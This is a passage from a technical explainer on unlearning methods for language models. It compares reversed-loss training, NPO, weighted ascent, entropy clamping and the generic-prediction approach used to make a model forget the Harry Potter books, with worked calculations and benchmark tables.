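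They tried plain reversal, and reversal followed by ordinary training on the retain set, with many learning rates and lengths of run. Most runs either barely changed the model or broke it. The outcome also depended on which images they wanted to remove:

- For images with an especially strong influence on the model's predictions, no run showed any sign of unlearning.
- For a random sample, some runs of plain reversal moved closer to retraining on the forgotten images but did significant damage elsewhere.
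- For another group of influential images, some runs with added retain training worked without breaking the model. They used about a quarter of the computation of full retraining to remove 0.2% of the data.

Several runs of plain reversal appeared to succeed when there were only ten random images to remove. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call this an illusion because they could identify the good runs only by checking them against the retrained models. A developer who tries enough settings on a small forget set will probably find one that looks right, but that doesn't show how to choose the setting in advance.

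### What retraining would have changed

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues trace these failures to the overlap between the forget set and the retain set, starting with a random forget set. A retrained model has never seen the forgotten examples, so to that model they are just new examples from the same source. Its accuracy on them should be close to its accuracy on any other test set. They prove that for a forget set of n examples, the probability of a difference of at least ε is no more than

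2 exp(−2nε²)

If a retrained classifier gets 90% of new images right, it should also get about 90% of the forgotten ones right. With 1,000 forgotten examples, the chance that the two accuracies differ by five percentage points or more is at most about 1.3%. Training that pushes accuracy on the forgotten images towards zero therefore moves the model away from the retrained one.

This result doesn't directly cover the Harry Potter novels, because they are not a random sample of the training data. A retrained model would predict their names and plot less accurately than typical text. But it should predict "said" or a closing quotation mark about as well as in any unfamiliar novel, and most tokens in the forget set are like these.

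The second part of their analysis does not require a random forget set. It uses a simple classifier with a separate weight w for each feature, where a feature always points to the correct label when it is present. The unlearning objective has the same form as GradDiff, and a penalty of λw²/2 keeps the weights small. They use an exponential loss because it allows an exact solution. Let d, r and f be the shares of all examples, retained examples and forgotten examples that have the feature. Their solutions then simplify to

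w(original) = W(d/λ)

w(retrained) = W(r/λ)

w(ascent with descent) = W((r − f)/λ)

where W(x), the Lambert function, is the number w for which w·e^w = x. For small x, it is close to x itself. The table gives three cases, each with 1,000 retained examples, 10 forgotten ones and λ = 10.

| Examples with the feature | Original weight | Retrained weight | Ascent with descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 retained, all 10 forgotten | 0.0108 | 0.0099 | −0.0994 |
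| 100 retained, 1 forgotten | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0 |
| 800 retained, 5 forgotten | 0.0740 | 0.0743 | 0.0291 |

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues remark that ascent moves the weight in the opposite direction from retraining, so doing nothing would be better. This is true in the last row, where retraining raises the weight slightly and ascent cuts it by more than half. In the first row, though, retraining lowers the weight and ascent starts in the same direction. Their proof covers only features that are no more common among the forgotten examples than among the retained ones, and it excludes features that are almost absent from the forgotten examples. It therefore doesn't cover the first row, where all the forgotten examples have the feature, compared with a tenth of the retained ones.

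Running the reversed loss for many steps overshoots the retrained weight. The final weight, −0.0994, is about 125 times as far from the retrained weight as the original was. With a learning rate of 0.001, the first step takes the weight from 0.0108 to 0.0098, almost exactly the retrained value. The second takes it to 0.0088, which is already farther from that value than the original was. At a tenth of that learning rate, it would take about 17 steps for the weight to become worse than the original. The weight settles at −0.0994 only because the penalty is strong. With λ = 1 there is no minimum, and the weight would keep falling forever.

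The three rows suggest what may happen with a novel series, though the proofs don't extend to language models, which are far more complicated than this classifier. Knowledge of Hogwarts is like the feature in the first row, much more common in the forget set than elsewhere, so reversal starts in the right direction and then goes too far. The skill of completing "my name is" is more like the feature in the second row. It is about equally useful in the novels and in other text, so retraining would preserve it, but under the reversed loss the forget and retain terms cancel, and no training signal maintains it.

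Cancellation can also do damage that later training doesn't repair. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues built a small example in which four identical data points support one decision, and the developer wants to forget two of them. Retraining would keep the other two, but reversal on the forgotten pair cancels ordinary training on the remaining pair, so all four drop out of the objective. In their example, the retrained classifier gets 11 of the 12 remaining points right, and the unlearned one gets 10. Further training on the retained data might not improve the unlearned classifier, because its new solution is a local minimum. The same could happen with Harry Potter facts that appear both in the novels and in a retain set such as a fan wiki.

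### Removing small batches of memorised text

Jang and colleagues, however, got plain reversal to work on short memorised passages. In their main experiment, each update covered all 32 passages to be removed, so one pass over the data was a single update. The scores below are averages over five randomly chosen sets of passages.

| Model size | Language benchmarks, before and after | Dialogue score, before and after | Average updates |
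|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 43.4, 39.9 | 9.4, 2.6 | 17.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 49.8, 49.7 | 11.5, 8.5 | 13.8 |
| 2.7 billion | 52.3, 51.9 | 11.5, 11.1 | 10.8 |

The largest model forgot the passages in about 11 updates with very little damage. The middle model lost hardly any accuracy on the benchmarks but about a quarter of its dialogue score, so the benchmarks alone would have understated the damage.

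These runs were short because Jang and colleagues had a good stopping rule. They compared the model's performance on the forget passages with its average on 10,000 passages it had never seen. For the largest model, next-token accuracy on the forget passages fell from 93.4% to 31.0%, against an average of 34.0% on unseen text. The rule approximates retraining the model without the forget passages, since a model that had never seen them should predict them about as well as other unseen text.

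Jang and colleagues found that removing 128 passages at once damaged models of every size, but removing four successive batches of 32 did almost no harm. Later batches also took fewer updates than the first. Larger batches may do more damage because they contain a wider mix of easy and hard-to-forget passages, so training keeps applying the reversed loss to passages the model has already forgotten until the batch average is low enough. Eldan and Russinovich's forget set would need more than 450 batches of 32, and Jang and colleagues tested only four.

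The damage also depended on the kind of text. Ten updates on eight passages lowered the 1.3B model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points when the passages were corporate emails, 1.9 when they came from books and 4.5 when they came from patents. The book passages also cut its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 57.4% to 49.5%. Jang and colleagues suggest that structured text, such as lists of addresses, does less harm than ordinary prose, which makes up most of a novel.

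Removing a memorised passage is also easier than removing a theme. One example from the book data is a publisher's list of office addresses. Before unlearning, the model reproduced the rest of the list perfectly. Afterwards it got as far as the Canadian office and then continued with "Level one: Just right. Level two: Great." This counts as success because the model no longer recites the page, even if it can still state that the publisher has an office in Toronto. A few changed predictions can break a recitation, since each word depends on the words before it. Removing the fact that Ron is Harry's friend requires a change in every context where it might come up, including many that aren't in the forget set.

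Maini and colleagues make a related distinction between people who appear in only a few documents and those who appear everywhere, such as presidents and superheroes. They are optimistic about removing the first group without much damage, but question what forgetting the second group would mean. Harry Potter is in the second group.

### Choosing when to stop

Jang and colleagues' stopping rule could help with removing the wording of the Harry Potter novels. A developer could stop when the model predicted the novels no better than it predicted recent fantasy novels that weren't in its training data. The rule wouldn't work as well for the facts, because a model retrained without the novels would still know much of the story from other writing, and testing on unseen books wouldn't reveal how much. The developer would have to guess how well such a model would score on questions about Hogwarts,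 and training with the reversed loss would push the score below that level without slowing down.

Watching for damage on the retain set is sensible, but it only shows when the run has gone too far, not whether the model has forgotten enough. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues recommend deciding how to choose settings before looking at the final scores, and checking how much the outcome changes with the step size and the stopping point. If moving the stopping point by a few steps breaks a good model, the good result was probably luck.

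There may not even be an early stopping point that matches retraining. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) proves this for a dataset designed so that a small group of examples keeps the model from learning a pattern in the rest. A simple clue predicts every label, while a more complicated clue works for most examples but points the wrong way for the small group. The complicated clue's two effects cancel, so the original model never learns it. A model retrained without the small group learns the complicated clue and comes to rely on it almost entirely. Reversing the loss eventually produces the same reliance, but if the simple clue is strong enough, this takes nearly as long as retraining. It is hard to think of a pattern that the Harry Potter novels would keep a model from learning in this way, so the result is more relevant to the general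 claim that a short reversed run approximates retraining.

A more practical problem is that some facts about Harry Potter need far more steps than others, as the calculation for a single prediction showed. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues make the same point about images and conclude that each example may need its own stopping value. Plain reversal has only one stopping point for the whole forget set. NPO and other bounded losses are designed to avoid this problem by weakening each example's gradient separately.

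## Limiting the reversed loss and protecting other knowledge

Most fixes that keep the reversed loss train the model on text it should remember, reduce the loss's effect on tokens the model has already forgotten, or penalise likely alternatives as well as the book's own words. These methods address different faults, so researchers often combine them.

### Retain terms and drift penalties

GradDiff adds an ordinary next-token loss on the retain set. A drift penalty uses the same text but compares the model with its original version. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which at one position is

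KL = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / p₀(v)]

where p₀(v) is the original model's probability for token v. It is zero when the two models agree on every token. A retain term rewards only the token that actually comes next, while a drift penalty also preserves the original model's uncertainty between, say, "said" and "asked". Wang and colleagues, who introduced the G-effect, added each of them to NPO on TOFU and found that the drift penalty protected other knowledge more strongly.

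In *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 400 passages of up to 512 tokens from the first Harry Potter novel to simulate memorisation, and then tried to remove them. The gap in the table compares how closely the model's text matches the book with how closely a reference model's text does, so zero is best. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss. A perplexity of 9 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens.

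| Method | Gap | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Accuracy on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 3.66 | 8.95 | 56.2% |
| Plain reversal | 0.46 | 47.28 | 50.9% |
| GradDiff | 0.53 | 9.18 | 49.0% |
| Reversal with drift penalty | 0.42 | 9.43 | 55.1% |
| NPO | 0.52 | 9.04 | 56.1% |
| Label-smoothed reversal, r = −0.2 | 0.08 | 28.92 | 54.2% |
| Label-smoothed reversal, r = −0.4 | 0.54 | 11.49 | 56.8% |

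The drift penalty removed most of the damage to ordinary English, with perplexity falling from 47 to 9, and did not weaken the forgetting. Pang and colleagues took the figures for plain reversal, GradDiff, the drift penalty and NPO from an earlier paper, so small differences between rows mean little, but this drop is large enough to be meaningful.

The protection can fail on other tasks, even when there is much less text to remove. Wang and colleagues used reversal with a drift penalty to remove invented authors from Llama 2 7B. Model utility fell from 0.63 to 0.54 when they removed 1% of the authors, and to zero when they removed 5% or 10%.

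### Why the forget term can still dominate

Suppose the model gives a token in the retain set a probability of 0.95 and a token in the forget set 0.001. With step size η, ordinary training raises the retain token's logit by 0.05η, while the reversed loss lowers the forget token's logit by 0.999η, about twenty times as much. The retain term's gradient grows only after the retain token loses probability, so the term responds to damage more than it prevents it. A drift penalty has no effect on the first step, because the model still matches its original version and the penalty's gradient is zero.

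Many developers cap the length of the combined gradient as a safeguard, but this can make the imbalance worse. Wang and colleagues capped the length at 1. With that cap, if the reversed loss contributes a gradient of length 1,000 and the retain term one of length 1, both shrink about a thousandfold. The weights then move by a safe amount, but almost entirely in the direction that lowers the reversed loss.

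*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) raises the weight on the retain term whenever the retain loss exceeds a limit, then lowers it slowly. It also trains the model on the retain set for several ordinary steps before each forgetting step. On the fan-wiki questions in MUSE-Books, the full method scored 65.8 out of 100. With the plain reversed loss in place of its own forget loss and nothing else changed, it scored 6.0. This suggests that even an adaptive retain term cannot limit the damage from a loss with no lower bound, though the researchers ran the comparison only once and gentler settings might have helped.

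### Negative preference optimization

NPO changes the forget loss itself. *Negative Preference Optimization* derives it from DPO by dropping the preferred answer from each pair. If π is the probability that the model gives to a whole answer in the forget set and π_ref is the original model's probability for it, the loss is

L(NPO) = (2/β) log(1 + (π/π_ref)^β)

averaged over the forget set. It can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of the reversed loss, ∇log π, multiplied by

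W = 2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β)

The weight W starts at 1, so the first step is the same as in plain reversal. W then shrinks as the answer becomes less likely, at a rate that depends on β.

| Answer's probability compared with the original | W with β = 1 | W with β = 0.5 | W with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A tenth | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| A thousandth | 0.002 | 0.06 | 0.67 |

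NPO approaches plain reversal as β approaches zero. A large β can stop the forgetting too early, because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of 20 tokens becomes half as likely, the whole answer becomes about a million times less likely. With β = 1, W is then close to zero and the push to forget has practically vanished, although a token that started at a probability of 0.98 is still at 0.49. With β = 0.1, W is still 0.4.

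This repair addresses collapse. The paper proves that, in a simple classifier whose forget examples barely overlap, the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under plain reversal, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. Doubling the length of a long run therefore doubles the distance under reversal but adds only a roughly fixed amount under NPO.

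When the task was to remove 5% of TOFU's authors from the chat version of Llama 2 7B, only NPO methods reached a forget quality above 0.05, the usual threshold for matching a retrained model. At 10%, only NPO with a retain term did so while preserving most of the model's utility. The retain term also improved forgetting as its weight rose from 0 to 2, but raising the weight to 5 made forgetting worse again. The researchers suggest that the improvement occurs because the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, which is roughly what retraining would do.

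Because the push fades, NPO can also stop with some of the knowledge still in place. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* argues that the retain term eventually balances the fading push, so training for longer doesn't help. It proposes adding a penalty that keeps pushing until the correct token's lead over its strongest competitor is no larger than in a retrained model. Adding this penalty to 14 unlearning methods on Llama 3.2 1B reduced the remaining knowledge in every case, but average utility fell from 0.27 to 0.11.

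### Confidence-weighted ascent

NPO gives every token in an answer the same weight, even if the model has already forgotten some of them. Wang and colleagues instead weight each token by a power of its own probability, in a method they call weighted gradient ascent (WGA):

L(WGA) = Σ p(x(t))^α log p(x(t))

If each step treats the weight p^α as constant, where p is the token's probability, the gradient on the token's logit has magnitude p^α(1 − p) instead of 1 − p. With α = 1, this magnitude is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and about 0.001 when p = 0.001.

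Wang and colleagues designed this weight to cancel the factor 1/p, which they call inverse confidence and blame for the excessive unlearning. In their run of plain reversal, 1/p exceeded 10¹⁷ at around step 30. A value that large means the token had become very unlikely, but training's push on its logit stays bounded.

Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, explain how a bounded push can still produce very large gradients. Because the push doesn't fade, the logits keep growing. The paper proves that either the weights or the gradients in the last layer must then grow without limit, and that this growth can spread to earlier layers. In a test of GradDiff on the small model Phi-1.5, gradients reached a size of about 10⁵. On this account, WGA works because it makes the bounded push fade, so the logits stop growing.

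WGA also reduces the share of the penalty that falls on ordinary words. In the invented sentence about the boy with the lightning scar, the 16 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, received about 93% of the first reversed step. With α = 5, the value Wang and colleagues used for removing 5% of TOFU's authors, those tokens would receive about 41%. But the weights depend on the model's confidence, not the words' meaning, so they don't reliably pick out the topic. When the researchers applied NPO's weighting to single tokens, "his" got a fairly large weight and parts of a literary prize's name got small ones.

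The next table shows their results for removing 10% of TOFU's authors from Llama 2 7B, with a drift penalty in every run. The first two columns give extraction strength, which is high if the model can complete an answer from a short prefix.

| Forget loss | Retained authors | Forgotten authors | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Plain reversal | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
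| NPO | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| NPO weights on single tokens | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| WGA | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.62 |

NPO lowered the targeted knowledge and the other knowledge about equally here, whereas WGA lowered mainly the targeted knowledge. The comparison puts plain reversal at a disadvantage, because it ran for the same five epochs at the same learning rate, while the researchers tuned α for WGA. WGA also matched a retrained model less well than plain reversal did, so whether it is better depends on how success is measured. In a later comparison by Li and colleagues, which used newer Llama models and different measures, NPO did better than WGA. When 10% of the authors were removed from Llama 3.1 8B, NPO scored 0.63 on a combined measure of forgetting and utility, compared with 0.52 for WGA and 0.50 for GradDiff.

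### Smoothing, bounded weights and clamped entropy

Pang and colleagues' label-smoothed reversal pairs each forget passage with several harmless passages. For Harry Potter, GPT-4o-mini wrote passages with similar meanings but without the unwanted content. A smoothing rate r sets each passage's coefficient in the loss, and a negative coefficient means that training penalises the passage. With four harmless passages and r = −0.4, the forget passage gets a coefficient of −1.32 and each harmless one gets +0.08. The harmless passages are in effect a retain term whose text closely resembles the forget set. They give the model some related text to move towards, but the penalty on the forget passage still has no lower bound.

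The results in the Harry Potter table depend heavily on the smoothing rate, r. At r = −0.2, the gap was much smaller than after plain reversal, but perplexity was still 28.9. At r = −0.4, perplexity fell to 11.5, but the gap was slightly larger than after plain reversal. The simple drift penalty did better than r = −0.4 on both measures. On a second model, OPT-2.7B, plain reversal produced a perplexity of about 10⁷¹. The best smoothing rate in the main comparison lowered it to 671,000, a level at which the model still produces gibberish, while the drift penalty kept it at 16.2.

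Garg and colleagues leave GradDiff's loss alone and limit how far the weights can move. They start from LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights W₀ and trains a small addition, the product of two thin matrices A and B. In the feedforward layers, where they saw most of the instability, they pass every entry of that product through a sine:

W = W₀ + sin(ωABᵀ)

No weight can then change by more than 1, and if training keeps pushing in one direction, the sine eventually turns back. The test was to remove 10% of TOFU's authors from Phi-1.5, which started with a utility of 0.52. Utility was 0.00 after plain reversal, 0.28 after GradDiff with ordinary LoRA and 0.52 with the sine. Forget quality with the sine was 0.94, a very close match to retraining. But a method that used ordinary LoRA and trained the model to be uncertain about the forget set also kept utility at 0.52,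 and its forget quality was 0.79. Limiting the weight changes may therefore be unnecessary if the developer chooses a better forget loss.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' forget loss also trains for uncertainty, but it has a stopping point for each token. They measure uncertainty by the entropy H, which is highest when every token in the vocabulary of size V is equally likely. The loss at one position is

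max(0, τ log V − H)

where τ is a fraction between 0 and 1. Once the entropy reaches τ log V, the gradient is exactly zero. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and τ = 0.5, for example, training stops pushing when the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 179 equally likely tokens. This loss addresses the squeezing effect as well as collapse, because a model that has moved all its probability from "Ron" to "Hermione" still has low entropy and still pays a penalty.

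It gives the best results so far on the Harry Potter novels in MUSE-Books. The scores are out of 100 and average five runs.

| Method | Copying from the novels | Questions about the novels | Questions about the fan wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reversal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GradDiff | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| NPO | 34.2 | 30.3 | 57.4 |
| SimNPO | 0.2 | 23.8 | 60.0 |
| BLADE | 0.0 | 8.9 | 63.8 |
| Retrained model | 14.5 | 30.3 | 68.7 |

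The clamped loss accounts for only part of the result. In single runs that each changed one part of the method, the wiki score fell from 65.8 to 9.2 without the limit on the retain loss and to 30.6 when the researchers trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter. Letting the entropy loss push the model to complete uncertainty lowered the score by only about five points.

The method also did less well on news articles. The model still scored 54.5 on questions about the articles it was supposed to forget, compared with 32.4 for a retrained model. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues suggest this is because the articles to forget are too similar to the articles to keep. By one measure of shared vocabulary, the two sets of articles are much more alike than the novels and the wiki.

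High entropy is also the wrong goal for most words in a novel. A model never trained on the books would still predict many ordinary words with near certainty, but the loss penalizes that certainty.

### The same answer in other words

None of the weighting schemes prevents the model from giving the forgotten fact in a different form. In an example from Li and colleagues, the model still gave Hsiao Yun-Hwa's language as English after NPO. The probability of the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06 and the truth-ratio score from 0.63 to 0.34, so unlearning appeared successful by the usual measures. NPO had lowered the probability of one particular sentence, but the model could still express the same fact in another.

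Li and colleagues' solution, bootstrapping, penalises the answers that the model itself finds most likely. The token version divides the penalty at each position between the actual token and the model's top few predictions. In the earlier example, the model gives Ron a probability of 0.90 and Hermione 0.09. If half the penalty stays on Ron, the actual token, and the other half is split between the two names in proportion to their probabilities, one step with η = 1 raises Hermione's logit by about 0.045 instead of 0.09. But Ron's logit also falls by only 0.055 instead of 0.10, so the result is mostly a smaller step in the same direction. When the model has nearly all its probability on a few names from the books, dividing the penalty among them does little to make other tokens more likely.

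The sequence version seems better suited to rewordings because it samples whole answers from the model and adds them to the forget set. A sentence such as "She mainly writes in English" would then become a target. In tests on TOFU, both versions steadily lowered the probability of the original answers and the likely alternatives.

The gain in the overall scores was modest. When 10% of the authors were to be removed from Llama 3.2 1B using a retain term, the combined score was 0.52 for GradDiff, 0.58 for NPO and 0.61 for sequence bootstrapping, compared with 0.64 for a retrained model. On a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, all the methods brought biology accuracy close to guessing, but MMLU accuracy was 54% after sequence bootstrapping, compared with 44% after NPO and 43% after GradDiff.

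Sampled answers also contain ordinary language, so penalising them can spread the damage that the reversed loss already does to common words. They may also contain reasonable guesses, such as "English" for Hsiao Yun-Hwa, and training the model not to make them would remove more than retraining without the topic would.

### What plain reversal can do under control

Plain reversal looks worst in experiments that run it for a fixed number of epochs, often long after it has stopped being useful. In Wang and colleagues' 60-step run, only steps before about step 20 could harm performance on the forget set more than on other data. Their weighted version works largely by keeping training within this range, and they describe it as a form of early stopping. They conclude that gradient ascent methods remain promising if the developer controls how far training goes.

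Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' results on TOFU show that reversal and NPO behave similarly in the early stages. When they trained Llama 3.2 1B to forget 1% of the authors, utility was 0.596 with either method, almost the same as the 0.597 of a model retrained without those authors. Forgetting was incomplete, however, because the answers to be forgotten still had a probability of 0.477 under reversal and 0.474 under NPO, compared with 0.166 for the retrained model. When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, utility fell to 0.008 under reversal and 0.454 under NPO, probably because the larger forget set meant more steps.

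This may help explain why Hu and colleagues found that plain reversal often matched newer methods on mixed prompts. In the *Negative Preference Optimization* tests, however, forget quality for the 1% task peaked at the sixth step and then dropped sharply, and the researchers saw no pattern a developer could use to decide when to stop on a new task.

### Choosing a repair

Plain reversal with a drift penalty and frequent testing is a reasonable way to remove a few memorised passages. It is simple, and more elaborate methods have shown little consistent advantage on tasks of that size.

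To remove the whole Harry Potter series, a developer should first write good questions about what the model should still know, since Peleg and colleagues got much better results from GradDiff with finer retain data. The next step would be to add a drift penalty and replace the plain reversed loss with one that fades, either NPO or WGA. Published comparisons differ on which is better, so it makes sense to test both on a small part of the forget set. Training a LoRA adapter instead of the full weights also lets the developer switch the change off if it goes wrong.

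If the model then gives the old facts in new words, the most direct remedy is to add its own sampled answers to the forget set. If it can still recite the novels, or has lost too much of the retain set, clamped entropy with an adaptive retain term has the strongest results on these books, though training takes about one and a half to two times as long as with most alternatives. None of these repairs trains the model to finish "Harry Potter's two best friends are" sensibly, so a developer who needs that has to train the model towards a replacement answer.

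## Training towards what a model that never read the books would say

After their trouble with the reversed loss, Eldan and Russinovich decided to train towards a plausible alternative to the actual next word at every position in the books. They chose what a model that had never read the books would probably predict, which they call the generic prediction. They then fine-tuned the model on the books with the ordinary loss, but with generic predictions as the targets. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the target might be "Sarah" instead of "Ron".

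### Why a replacement word is easier to learn

An ordinary training step of size η towards a replacement token r raises r's logit by η(1 − p(r)) and lowers the logit of every other token v by ηp(v), so the old answer's logit falls fastest when the model is most confident in it. If "Ron" has a probability of 0.90, its logit falls by 0.90η, compared with 0.10η under the reversed loss.

Suppose "Hermione" has a probability of 0.09 and the replacement, "her", has the remaining 0.01. With η = 1, three steps bring "her" to 0.50, "Ron" to 0.32 and "Hermione" to 0.18. "Hermione" first rises to about 0.22 after two steps, then falls. The reversed loss took seven steps to replace "Ron" with "Hermione" as the most likely word.

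The difference is much larger for a well-known fact. If "Ron" starts with a probability of 0.999 and the replacement is the only alternative, the replacement becomes more likely than "Ron" on the fourth step. Under the reversed loss, the same change takes about 502 steps.

Finding good replacements is the hard part, because nobody has a model that never read the books. Eldan and Russinovich estimate what such a model would predict in two ways and combine the estimates.

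### The reinforced model

They first train the model further on the forget set, for three passes, which makes it more inclined to continue any text in the style of Harry Potter. This reinforced model completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even though the prompt doesn't mention the series. Tokens whose logits rise during this extra training probably belong to the topic, so the method pushes them down:

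v(generic) = v(baseline) − α · ReLU(v(reinforced) − v(baseline))

Each v is the list of logits for all possible next tokens, and the baseline is the model before the extra training. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the formula changes only the logits that rose. Eldan and Russinovich set α to 5. Here is the calculation with invented logits:

| Token | Baseline | Reinforced | Increase | Generic logit |
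|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 10 | 11 | 1 | 10 − 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Hermione | 9.5 | 10.5 | 1 | 9.5 − 5 × 1 = 4.5 |
| her | 6 | 5.9 | 0 | 6 − 5 × 0 = 6 |

"Her" now has the highest logit, so it becomes the target.

The formula fails if the extra training only changes the order of the two names. In one of Eldan and Russinovich's examples, Harry leaves Dumbledore's office and goes to find one of his friends. The baseline might rank "Ron" first, while the reinforced model, which predicts the plot better, ranks "Hermione" first. If the reinforced logits were 9.8 for "Ron" and 10.6 for "Hermione", the generic logits would be 10 and 4, so "Ron" would remain the most likely name, with a higher probability than before.

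Eldan and Russinovich also found that the extra training makes almost no difference when the passage has already named a main character. By then the model gives the next name a probability close to 1, so an ordinary training step barely changes the prediction, and a reversed step would barely change it either.

The ReLU adds another weakness, because adding the same number to every reinforced logit can change the formula's result without changing the reinforced model's probabilities. If every reinforced logit in the table were lower by 1, the reinforced model would make the same predictions, but no logit would have risen, so "Ron" would remain the target. A short fine-tuning run may not shift the logits that much, and Eldan and Russinovich report that the formula seemed to work better with the ReLU than without it.

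### Replacing the names

The second way to estimate generic predictions is to hide the topic from the model. Eldan and Russinovich gave GPT-4 random passages from the forget set and asked it to list their distinctive names and expressions, with a generic substitute for each. The combined list had about 1,500 anchor terms. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball", "Harry" became "Jon" and "Ron" became "Tom".

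"Who's Harry Potter?" replaces names and terms from the books with generic substitutes and records what the baseline model predicts at each position in the altered text. "Harry Potter studies" might lead to "magic", but "Jon studies" would more likely lead to "art" or "the sciences". During fine-tuning, the model sees the original text and learns to give the predictions it made for the altered text. It therefore learns to continue a passage about Harry as it would continue one about Jon.

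Eldan and Russinovich want to break the link between Harry Potter and Hogwarts, so they have to give the model the original names while training it to predict the new continuations. Renaming Harry inside the model would not be enough, because a user could swap the names in the prompt and change them back in the answer.

The full procedure applies the formula to the baseline's logits on the altered text and the reinforced model's logits on the original. This can correct the case where the extra training only reordered the names. Suppose that on the altered text, about Jon and Tom, the baseline gives "Tom" a logit of 8, "her" 6, and "Ron" and "Hermione" 3 each. On the original, the reinforced model gives "Ron" 9.8 and "Hermione" 10.6. The logits for both names are now about 7 higher than the baseline's, so their generic logits fall below −30, and "Tom" comes first.

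In one passage from Eldan and Russinovich, the training targets replace "Ron" with "her", "Harry" with "Jack" and "wands" with "gaze". For most ordinary words, the target should be close to what the model would have predicted already, so the training disturbs the model's English much less than a penalty on every word would.

The method keeps only the token with the highest logit as the target and discards the rest of the distribution. If the model gives "said" a probability of 0.6 and "asked" 0.4, the target is always "said", and training makes the model more certain than it should be.

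### "My name is Jon"

Name replacement also teaches the model that Harry introduces himself as Jon. To reduce this, Eldan and Russinovich leave repeated anchor terms out of the loss and lower the logits of substitutes for names that have already appeared, so "Jon" is less likely to become a target once a passage has mentioned Harry.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose a simpler solution in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*. They change the name back in the predictions by moving the probability the model gives to "Jon" onto "Harry". The target after "my name is" is then correctly "Harry", while other predictions still come from a passage about someone else. They also instruct the model to use what it knows about the substitute person, because the altered passage may still contain facts about the original one.

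### Results and ablation

Eldan and Russinovich scored the model's familiarity with the books on 300 prompts. A completion that revealed a detail unique to the books counted five times as much as one that only included the series' themes, so the score is not the share of prompts on which the model showed knowledge. They also used 30 prompts to measure the total probability the model assigned to topic-specific next tokens. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, HellaSwag tests common sense, and WinoGrande tests which person or thing a pronoun refers to.

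| Fine-tuning steps | 0 | 20 | 60 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, completions | 0.290 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Familiarity, next-token probability | 0.244 | 0.062 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.440 | 0.431 | 0.417 | 0.414 |
| HellaSwag | 0.577 | 0.569 | 0.562 | 0.557 |
| WinoGrande | 0.663 | 0.676 | 0.666 | 0.657 |

Most of the forgetting happened in the first 20 steps. Another 100 steps removed much of what was left and lowered the ARC-Challenge score by a further 0.017. There was no sudden collapse, so a developer who stopped somewhat late would lose little.

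The fine-tuned model usually wrote ordinary English about the topic. It completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "a talking cat and a dragon", and wrote that Ron and Hermione went to the park to play basketball. After "Harry Potter studies", the probability of "magic" fell from 0.22 to zero, and that of "the" rose from 0.09 to 0.57.

These familiarity scores are weaker evidence than the benchmark scores. GPT-4 helped write the prompts and grade the answers. Eldan and Russinovich checked the final completions by hand because they found its grading inaccurate. They also reported a few leaks, including the wizarding insult "Mudblood", and released the model so that others could look for more.

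"Who's Harry Potter?" reports tests of each half of the method alone. With the reinforced model and no name replacement, familiarity never dropped "by more than a factor of 0.3" (probably meaning 30%) in any setting tested, and this version failed completely on the prompt about Harry's best friends. Name replacement alone could match the full method's familiarity score, but it lowered benchmark scores more, with WinoGrande at 0.61 instead of about 0.66 and HellaSwag at 0.54 instead of about 0.56. Name replacement therefore seems to cause most of the forgetting, while the reinforced model reduces the loss in benchmark scores.

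### Other subjects

Eldan and Russinovich doubted that the method would work as well on non-fiction. Harry Potter is full of names and invented words that GPT-4 can list, but a textbook has fewer distinctive terms and more ideas. Replacing "natural selection" with another term would not hide the theory from a model that reads the rest of the chapter. GPT-4 also knew the Harry Potter books already, which may have helped it pick out terms, although the researchers' early experiments suggested that it could find useful terms in unfamiliar text.

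Results on news articles support the doubt. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on MUSE-News, the method reduced accuracy on questions about the articles to forget from 63.9 to 21.2 out of 100, but also reduced accuracy on questions about the articles to keep from 55.2 to 28.3. Plain reversal took both to zero, so training towards replacements was still better.

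### Averaging over many names

Using a single substitute name can teach the model to give wrong answers confidently. For example, if another person's name replaces a historian's, the model may learn to give that person's birthplace as the historian's. Liu and colleagues therefore averaged the model's predictions over 20 substitute names and trained it to match the full averaged distribution, not just the most likely token.

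Suppose the model gives a different town a probability of 0.9 for each of the 20 names, and always gives 0.1 to a word such as "unknown". Averaging the 20 predictions leaves each town with a probability of only 0.045, while "unknown" stays at 0.1 and becomes the most likely word. Liu and colleagues observed a similar effect. Their model indicated that the information was unavailable for more than 90% of questions about the people it was supposed to forget, although they had trained it only on encyclopedia pages and never on refusals.

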